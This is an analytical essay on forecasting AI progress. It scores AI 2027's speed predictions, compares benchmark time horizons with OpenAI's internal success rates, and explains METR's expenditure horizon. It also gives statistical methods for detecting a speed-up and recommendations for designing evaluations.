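Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, score its predictions about the speed of progress by dividing each quantity's actual pace by its predicted pace and averaging the results. Averaged across categories, progress by early 2026 was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the last two figures less informative, but a critic who preferred them could call the scenario considerably more accurate.

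Their score can be converted into dates. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the score to about 75%, which moves the period to between August 2027 and the end of 2028. The authors expect somewhat later dates because they think growth in computing power and staff will slow.

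Few forecasts of slope ratios have reached their target dates. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR estimated a factor of about 2 at Anthropic. METR's estimate does not clearly refute Greenblatt's forecast, because it covers one company, includes speedup from causes other than AI, and has a low end of 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

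Forecasts of distant dates have done worst. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd calls that estimate "woefully off", though events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. Todd also says the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries turned out smaller than expected.

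Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, based on quantities such as the computing capacity of the brain. Cotra then calculated when growth in hardware, spending and algorithms would make that much computation available, and the resulting dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the assumptions held up but the date was about twenty years too late. This verdict is provisional because the actual date is still unknown. It compares Cotra's date with current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

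### From test scores to useful work

A forecast of test scores can be right even if the consequences people expected do not follow. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that predictions of very fast improvement were correct, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and counts that forecast as correct.

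A forecaster could have predicted the doubling time correctly and still been wrong about the software market. Malo and colleagues study one route from capability to economic effect, in which firms might use AI agents to build their own software instead of buying it. For this to affect the market, agents have to become more capable, people have to build more software, that software has to replace paid products, and customers have to stop buying. Capability and software creation rose sharply around early 2025, but the evidence on buying is mixed. In one survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one purchase because it could build the software with agents, yet purchased software gained share in US investment.

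#### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared the test-based forecasts with records of how AI companies use their own models. Naam reports that AI at Google succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes. The figure for OpenAI was 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam says the gap is growing.

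OpenAI's published figures support the claim about the level. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI. Suppose all the tasks in each group had the middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours). A logistic curve through each month's two points then gives these horizons:

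| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the curve extends far below the shortest tasks in the data.

The claim about growth depends much more on the success rate. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At 5 points per doubling, the predicted doubling time is 3.7 months. Progress on OpenAI's real work was almost that fast when measured at 50% success, but about a fifth as fast at 80%, the success rate Naam uses.

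One possible reason is that some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. An AI might have a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours when every task is possible. If one task in ten is impossible because of a missing file or a badly worded request, the AI has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. This lowers its 80% horizon to about 43 minutes, but its 50% horizon only to about 6 hours. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the AI would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was. Naam adjusts for such failures and says that the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

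There is still a case for using an 80% success threshold. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main problem with these systems and that a graph based on 50% success does not address it. An employer who can't easily check the work should care more about the slow-growing 80% horizon.

#### Replies to Naam

Part of the gap in level arises because the two sides count different people's time. METR's horizons reflect people with little context. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own experienced staff, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold difference in time that METR found between outside contractors and maintainers would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, but argues that the gaps are larger.

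OpenAI also cautions that its figures partly reflect which tasks staff give the agents. The figures would understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if staff learned to pick tasks the agents are good at.

A constant gap between the horizons on tests and at work would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But if the 80% horizon at work doubles only every 19 months, five doublings take nearly eight years, and the horizon on tests moves further ahead in the meantime. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether the growth rates differ, which seven months of data from one company can't settle.

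METR's report of the same month partly supports both sides. Kinniment and colleagues found continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can check, which Naam doesn't deny. But on work that needs judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. METR had explained in a July note on metrics that if an agent's horizon were stable across tasks, one could predict its performance on a new task without testing it. OpenAI's success rates vary widely across different kinds of research task, which suggests that the horizon is far from stable.

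AI can be useful well below 80% reliability if people supervise it, which is the best reply to Naam. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an AI agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes. If the researcher redoes the failures, the average task takes just under two hours, which saves about a third of the time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. A company could progress much faster even if its agents rarely finish long tasks alone.

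In one internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. These figures are good evidence that the agents are useful, but weak evidence of how much they speed up research, because people can overestimate a tool's benefit and a company pays less than list price for its own models.

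### A target stated in money

Time horizons leave out what the AI costs to run. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that includes this cost, the expenditure horizon. For a problem with a continuous score, such as making a program faster, it compares how much an AI agent and people improve the score at each budget. The agent achieves more on small budgets, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which people overtake it.

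For example, suppose people find a 1% improvement for every $2,500 they spend, while an agent that spends B thousand dollars finds an improvement of 0.8 × √B percent. With $1,000, the agent achieves 0.8% and people achieve 0.4%. With $4,000, both achieve 1.6%, so the expenditure horizon is $4,000. With $9,000, the agent achieves 2.4% and people achieve 3.6%.

The horizon differs from the amount the agent saves. In the example, the best plan is to stop the agent at $1,000, when another dollar spent on it would buy no more than a dollar spent on a person. People would have charged $2,000 for the same 0.8%, so the agent saves $1,000, a quarter of the horizon. METR considers the saving a somewhat better measure of economic value but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

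METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. Two prolific contributors said in interviews that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then ran six agents starting from record number 78, each with a budget of more than $10,000.

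The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. People had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the contest, so METR concluded that agents working alone had little effect on the contest's progress. The test did not cover people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them.

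AI labour can be cheap even though the horizons are low. Redwood Research estimates that AI costs roughly 3% as much as a human on tasks at the AI's 50% horizon, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. In most of METR's runs, however, 70% to 90% of the spending went on experiments. METR thinks a more efficient setup would have cut costs a lot without changing the horizons dramatically, because the agents had mostly run out of improvements to find.

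A forecast in dollars needs as many conditions as a forecast in hours. The price of human work matters most. If a 1% improvement really costs people $5,000 in the example above, the horizon rises from $4,000 to $16,000. METR points out that such an error should roughly preserve the ratios between models, so the horizon's growth is a safer target than its level. The forecast also has to name the starting record, since an agent will find less to improve in a program that other agents have already worked on. And if a company has trained its model on the contest, the result is weak evidence about other research.

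The expenditure horizon can also be undefined, because the human and agent curves cross only if the agent stops improving sooner than people do. *TasteVal* (October 2026) compared AI systems with human experts on AI research tasks, pricing GPU time at $2.50 an hour and human time at $119. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money, so there was no well-defined expenditure horizon within the budgets tested. METR had foreseen this case in July and suggested instead measuring how many dollars an agent needs for each further 1% of improvement, which doesn't require a human curve.

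## Designing evaluations that can support forecasts

A testing group with a fixed budget can spend it on harder tasks, retesting old models, or testing new ones more often. The best choice depends on which quantity forecasters want to predict.

### What each target requires

To measure the level of today's best model, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails. In the logistic model, the information a task gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.02 when p is 98%. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* puts the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 at 98% on METR's 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and concludes that they add roughly zero information. By the formula, the 82 tasks together give about as much information as six tasks that the model solves half the time.

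Testers need about 50 tasks within two doublings of the horizon to estimate the horizon with a standard error of half a doubling, assuming a steepness β of 0.6, which is typical of METR's results. For a horizon of 16 hours, those tasks would take people between 4 and 64 hours. They also have to be different tasks, since repeated attempts at one task add little information.

Measuring horizons at very high success rates requires far more tasks. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An AI that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score would barely be enough to show that a model is more than 99% reliable. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

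Forecasters who want to measure the long-run rate of progress should keep easy tasks in their evaluations, because those are the only ones that early models could sometimes do. The measurements of early models can be quite rough, and METR says the trend would look much the same whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds. Keeping the same scale for years matters more, because lengthening the series reduces the error in the slope faster than adding models does.

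Detecting a change of speed requires frequent measurements before and after it. When Nguyen and Fithian analysed METR's plot in October 2026, the newest model on it was from May. If the speed had changed in June, the plot would have contained no evidence of it.

For a progress type, people have to write the rule before they see the data. Anthropic's safety threshold, as Cotra describes it, specifies a ratio of 2 and a cause but leaves open which earlier rate counts as "sustained". A more complete rule might be: "On 31 December 2027, fit a straight line to the ECI scores of all models that set a record that year. Progress has accelerated if the 90% interval for the slope is entirely above 14 points a year." The rule should also cover what happens if Epoch AI revises the index or if only three models set a record.

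### How long it takes to detect a change of speed

Suppose 12 frontier models come out each year, and each measured horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 doublings. Horizons grow by 3 doublings a year until a known date, when the rate changes. Testers then fit a new line to only the models released since that date.

After T years, there are 12T such models. The variance formula for a slope then gives a standard error of

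σ / T^1.5

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a change if the estimate differs from the old speed by more than 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. If the speed changes by δ doublings a year, the wait is therefore

T = (2.8σ / δ)^(2/3)

If the speed doubles, δ is 3 and T is 0.60 years, or about 7 months. If it rises 1.3-fold, δ is 0.9 and T is 1.34 years, or about 16 months.

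| Design | Speed doubles | Speed rises 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 months | 16 months |
| 24 releases a year | 6 | 13 |
| Noise of 0.25 doublings | 5 | 10 |
| Noise of 1 doubling | 11 | 26 |
| Earlier speed estimated from an equally long period | 9 | 20 |

Twelve releases a year is realistic. METR added 15 models to its results between July 2025 and May 2026, though some were not at the frontier. But the assumed noise may be too low for the newest models, since the interval for Opus 4.6 implies an error of nearly one doubling.

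Halving the noise shortens the wait more than doubling the number of releases does, and testers can reduce some of the noise by adding tasks. However, some of the deviation from the trend comes from real differences in ability between models, which extra tasks can't remove.

The calculation assumes normally distributed errors of known size, evenly spaced releases, an exactly known earlier speed and a sudden change on a known date. It also treats the number of models as continuous, whereas with monthly releases, seven models give 75% power and eight give 90%. Most of these assumptions make the wait look shorter than it would be in practice, and each evaluation's results also take weeks to appear.

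Testers could detect a change sooner by assuming that the new line starts where the old one ended, which would cut the waits to 4.5 and 10 months. But they could then mistake a one-off jump for an increase in speed, as could easily have happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The slower method is safer unless testers have good reason to rule out a jump.

### Early detection and false alarms

Ho and colleagues detected acceleration much faster in simulations. In one example, they simulated 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. The models' capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then rose faster, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and counted only scores within certain limits, such as 5% to 95%. They then estimated capability from these scores and looked for a bend in the trend, using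 the same program that found a ratio of 1.95 in the real data.

With moderate noise, the program flagged a doubling of speed within 2 to 3 months if all the models had sped up. Much of the difference between this result and 7 months comes from the data. The example has 60 models a year, with noise of 0.05 units in their capability, about one month of progress at the real rate of 0.55 units a year. The power formula gives a little under 3 months for those numbers. The comparison is rough because the program focused on frontier models, which are only some of the 60.

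Noise had the largest effect on detection time. When it rose eightfold, from half to four times the baseline level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average, almost exactly the factor of 4 that the power formula predicts (8^(2/3) = 4). The share of models that sped up had the second-largest effect. Detection was 27% faster when all of them sped up than when only a quarter did.

In the simulations, the size of the speed-up hardly affected how long it took to detect, although by the formula a fourfold speed-up should take about half as long to detect as a twofold one. One possible reason is that detection can't take much less than two or three months, because a few models have to come out after the change before anyone can fit a line to them.

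The program also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations without a speed-up, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This is probably because the program chooses the breakpoint itself and then checks whether the slope ratio is above a threshold, without accounting for the ratio's uncertainty. If the breakpoint is near the end of the series, a few lucky models can produce a steep slope.

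Suppose forecasters think there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up. If the program catches every real speed-up and has a 38% false alarm rate, an alarm raises the probability to only 40%. A positive result from the slower test, which catches 80% of speed-ups and has a 5% false alarm rate, raises it to 80%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using their alarm as a reason to investigate, together with other evidence.

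Testers can choose how much delay to accept for fewer false alarms. In the power calculation, allowing a false alarm rate of 38% instead of 5% would shorten the time needed to detect a doubling from 7 months to 5. If the true ratio is 2 and the threshold for the estimate is also 2, about half of the estimates will fall short however much data there is. With a threshold of 1.5, testers would detect a doubling more reliably, but they would also flag smaller speed-ups.

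Repeated checks cause more false alarms because each one adds another opportunity for noise to cross the threshold. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of checks. With twelve monthly checks, each uses a level of about 0.4%, and the time needed to detect a doubling rises from 7 months to about 9. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing better methods from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for analyzing data as they arrive.

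Testers could also use a quick alarm first, then apply a strict test only to models released after the alarm. If the two stages are independent, about 2% of periods without a speed-up would trigger both (38% × 5%). The second stage would add a wait of about 7 months, unless testers respond to the alarm by adding tasks to reduce the noise.

Whether to act before the second result depends on the consequences of a mistake. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches its threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Acting on a false alarm would mean taking these precautions earlier than necessary, while waiting too long could leave the company with a rapidly improving model and weak security. Anthropic should therefore tolerate many more false alarms than a researcher who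 wants to publish a finding that progress has accelerated.

### Connecting two versions of a test

When testers revise a test, they can connect the old and new scales by running the same AI models, called anchor systems, on both versions. They need to be able to tell from the anchors' results whether the new test shifts the scale, multiplying every horizon by the same factor, and whether it stretches the scale, changing the doubling time.

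A few anchors with similar scores can reveal a shift, but they give little information about a stretch, because estimating a stretch means fitting a slope, and that is hard to do from points that are close together. If the anchors' old scores span two doublings instead of six, testers need about nine times as many anchors for the same precision.

Costa estimates that testers would need 31 anchor systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% stretch between the two versions of METR's tasks, and 23 for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. These estimates assume that the noise and the spread of scores don't change. The existing comparisons use only seven and six systems, respectively, which is enough to reliably detect a stretch of about 25%.

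A 25% stretch is a serious error because it would make a steady doubling time of four months look like 3.2 months. If old models kept their old scores and new models had only new ones, the trend would seem to speed up 1.25-fold at the revision, almost as much as the 1.3-fold change that takes 16 months to detect.

The choice of anchors matters as well as the number. Seven models in METR's January 2026 comparison have horizons on both versions. Two are GPT-4 models with old horizons under 10 minutes, and the other five have old horizons of 56 minutes or more. The estimated stretch therefore depends heavily on GPT-4, and there are no anchors between 10 and 56 minutes. That gap includes the upper part of the flat section that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

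A better set of models would have about five for each doubling between 5 minutes and 5 hours. They should come from several companies, in case the new tasks suit one company's models.

#### Retesting old models

Each evaluation takes METR one to two weeks and involves about 1,000 runs, so adding 24 anchors one at a time would take between six months and a year. Running several evaluations at once could shorten this, and testers have already worked out how to run the old models.

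Companies also withdraw old models, so testers have to test them while they are still available. METR ran its new tasks on GPT-4-32k and o1-preview with its old software before those models were withdrawn. Open-weight models stay available because anyone can keep a copy, and Costa recommends regularly retesting a fixed panel of them. METR measured several on its original tasks, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but none of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's audit has a measured horizon on the revised tasks.

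An analyst could still use the old results to compare withdrawn models with new ones on the 102 tasks that METR left unchanged in January. The comparison would be limited, though, because as many as 66 of those tasks may be steps that take people only seconds.

### Paying for longer tasks

*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR needs tasks of 16 hours to 5 days and that the problem is easy to fix, since METR has the money. The cost of timing people on tasks suggests that the fix would not be easy to repeat.

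Suppose METR wants 50 tasks between 4 and 64 hours long, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The tasks would average about 22 hours. Timing four people on each would take about 4,300 hours and cost roughly $650,000 at $150 an hour. The same design for a horizon of one working month would cost nearly $7 million. The cost doubles whenever the horizon does. These figures exclude the cost of designing the tasks.

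Expert estimates of task length cost much less than timings but are less accurate. Under the error model in METR (2026), the geometric mean of four successful timings would be within a factor of about 1.6 of a task's true length as often as an expert estimate is within a factor of 4.

A reasonable compromise is to estimate how long people would take on every long task, then time people on a random sample of those tasks. Random errors in the estimates partly average out over many tasks, but forecasters also need to know whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If METR's error model is right, timing one person on each of ten randomly chosen tasks would measure the average error to within a factor of a little over two. The sample has to be random because the tasks that are easiest to time may also be the easiest to estimate.

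Testers should assign people to tasks at random within each field. This would prevent the bias that ErnestScribbler could not rule out, in which stronger people get the harder tasks. Testers should also record failed attempts and the reasons for them. METR left failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but other analysts can't judge that decision without the records.

Graded scores, like those behind METR's expenditure horizon, also give more information about each expensive task than a pass or fail does.

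### Tools and token budgets

An AI agent's score depends partly on the software that gives it tools and on how many tokens (pieces of text) it may use. To forecast the level, testers should give each model the tools that suit it best. METR tries out tools on a small separate set of tasks before the main evaluation. Its options include two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

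For a forecast of speed, changing the tools between models makes it harder to tell whether the models or the tools improved. Testers can hold the tools constant, but then newer models may score too low because their developers trained them for different tools. The best solution is probably to test each frontier model both with the constant tools and with the tools it was trained for, and publish two series, though this would roughly double the number of runs. The difference between the series would show how much of the trend comes from better tools.

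Costa warns that scores at a single token budget can understate a system's ability or even change which of two systems ranks higher, and recommends measuring performance at several budgets. Costa's example of good practice is an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It used fixed tools, controlled token budgets and unpublished tasks, and reported cost alongside the capability estimate.

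An evaluation can fix its budget in dollars as well as in tokens. As tokens get cheaper, $100 buys more of them each year, so scores can rise even if the models stay the same. A dollar budget is therefore useful for forecasting what an employer can get for $100, but misleading as a measure of how much the models have improved.

### Access to unreleased models

Unreleased models let testers see a change in the pace of progress earlier and give them more data points, as three internal models did in METR's assessment of Anthropic. But outsiders can't retest such models, and the company may redact much of the evidence.

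Testers can limit the harm from redactions through the terms of access. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This at least lets readers see where they are relying on METR's judgment.

For a forecast of how fast capabilities improve, a company should also agree in advance to submit every model above a certain size when its training ends. Otherwise it could change the slope of the trend by submitting only its best models or delaying a weak one. Testers should publish one series for public models and another that includes internal models, and date every model in the second series by when its training ended. Outsiders could then reproduce the public series and see how much the internal models change the result.

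### Second programmes and open data

Using several evaluation programmes with different tasks would protect forecasters from an error in any one of them. Costa's audit lists 16 sources of measurements, but METR supplied so many of the results that the record is only about as diverse as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. Testing more models on METR's tasks does not remove an error that all its measurements share. If a second programme's measurements shared a different error, with the same variance as METR's and independent of it, averaging the two programmes' results would halve the variance from these errors.

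The second programme should test many of the same models, so that analysts can separate differences between the tests from differences between the models. It also needs its own tasks and should time its own group of people doing them. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks, grouped by how long a human would take, are a useful start, but they cover one company's work and come from the company itself. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for AI labs to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up AI development, which could produce comparable data from several companies.

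#### Results for individual tasks

Publishing results for each task takes little work compared with producing them. METR does this, which is why Nguyen and Fithian could refit its data. Testers can publish the results without revealing the tasks. METR has made only 34 of its 228 tasks public, so companies can't train on most of them.

Ho and colleagues had to use average scores for whole benchmarks because many benchmarks have no public results for individual questions. They point out that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would treat them as two benchmarks and give the same questions twice the weight. With data on individual questions, the split would make no difference.

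Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots alongside time horizons, especially when a test gains longer tasks. The first plots each task's difficulty for AIs against the time people take to complete it. The second plots each AI's chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the AI's release date. If difficulty hardly rises between one week and one month of human time, the first plot will be flat over that range, and forecasters will know to expect rapid growth in the horizon that is weak evidence of greater ability. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on time horizon diagnostics in METR's November update, which added much longer tasks.

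#### Several analyses of the same data

METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices is a good example of publishing results under several methods. It compares 11 alternative success curves on the same attempts and tests many of them on task families left out of the fit. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of 2, and 50% horizons that differ by less.

Publishing many estimates can make it easier for people to pick whichever one supports their view. Testers can limit this by naming the main method before they test a new model and labelling the others as checks. They should also recalculate the doubling time and the slope ratio under each method, because a method that changes every horizon by 30% may leave their growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler did this for doubling times and found them much more stable than the horizons.
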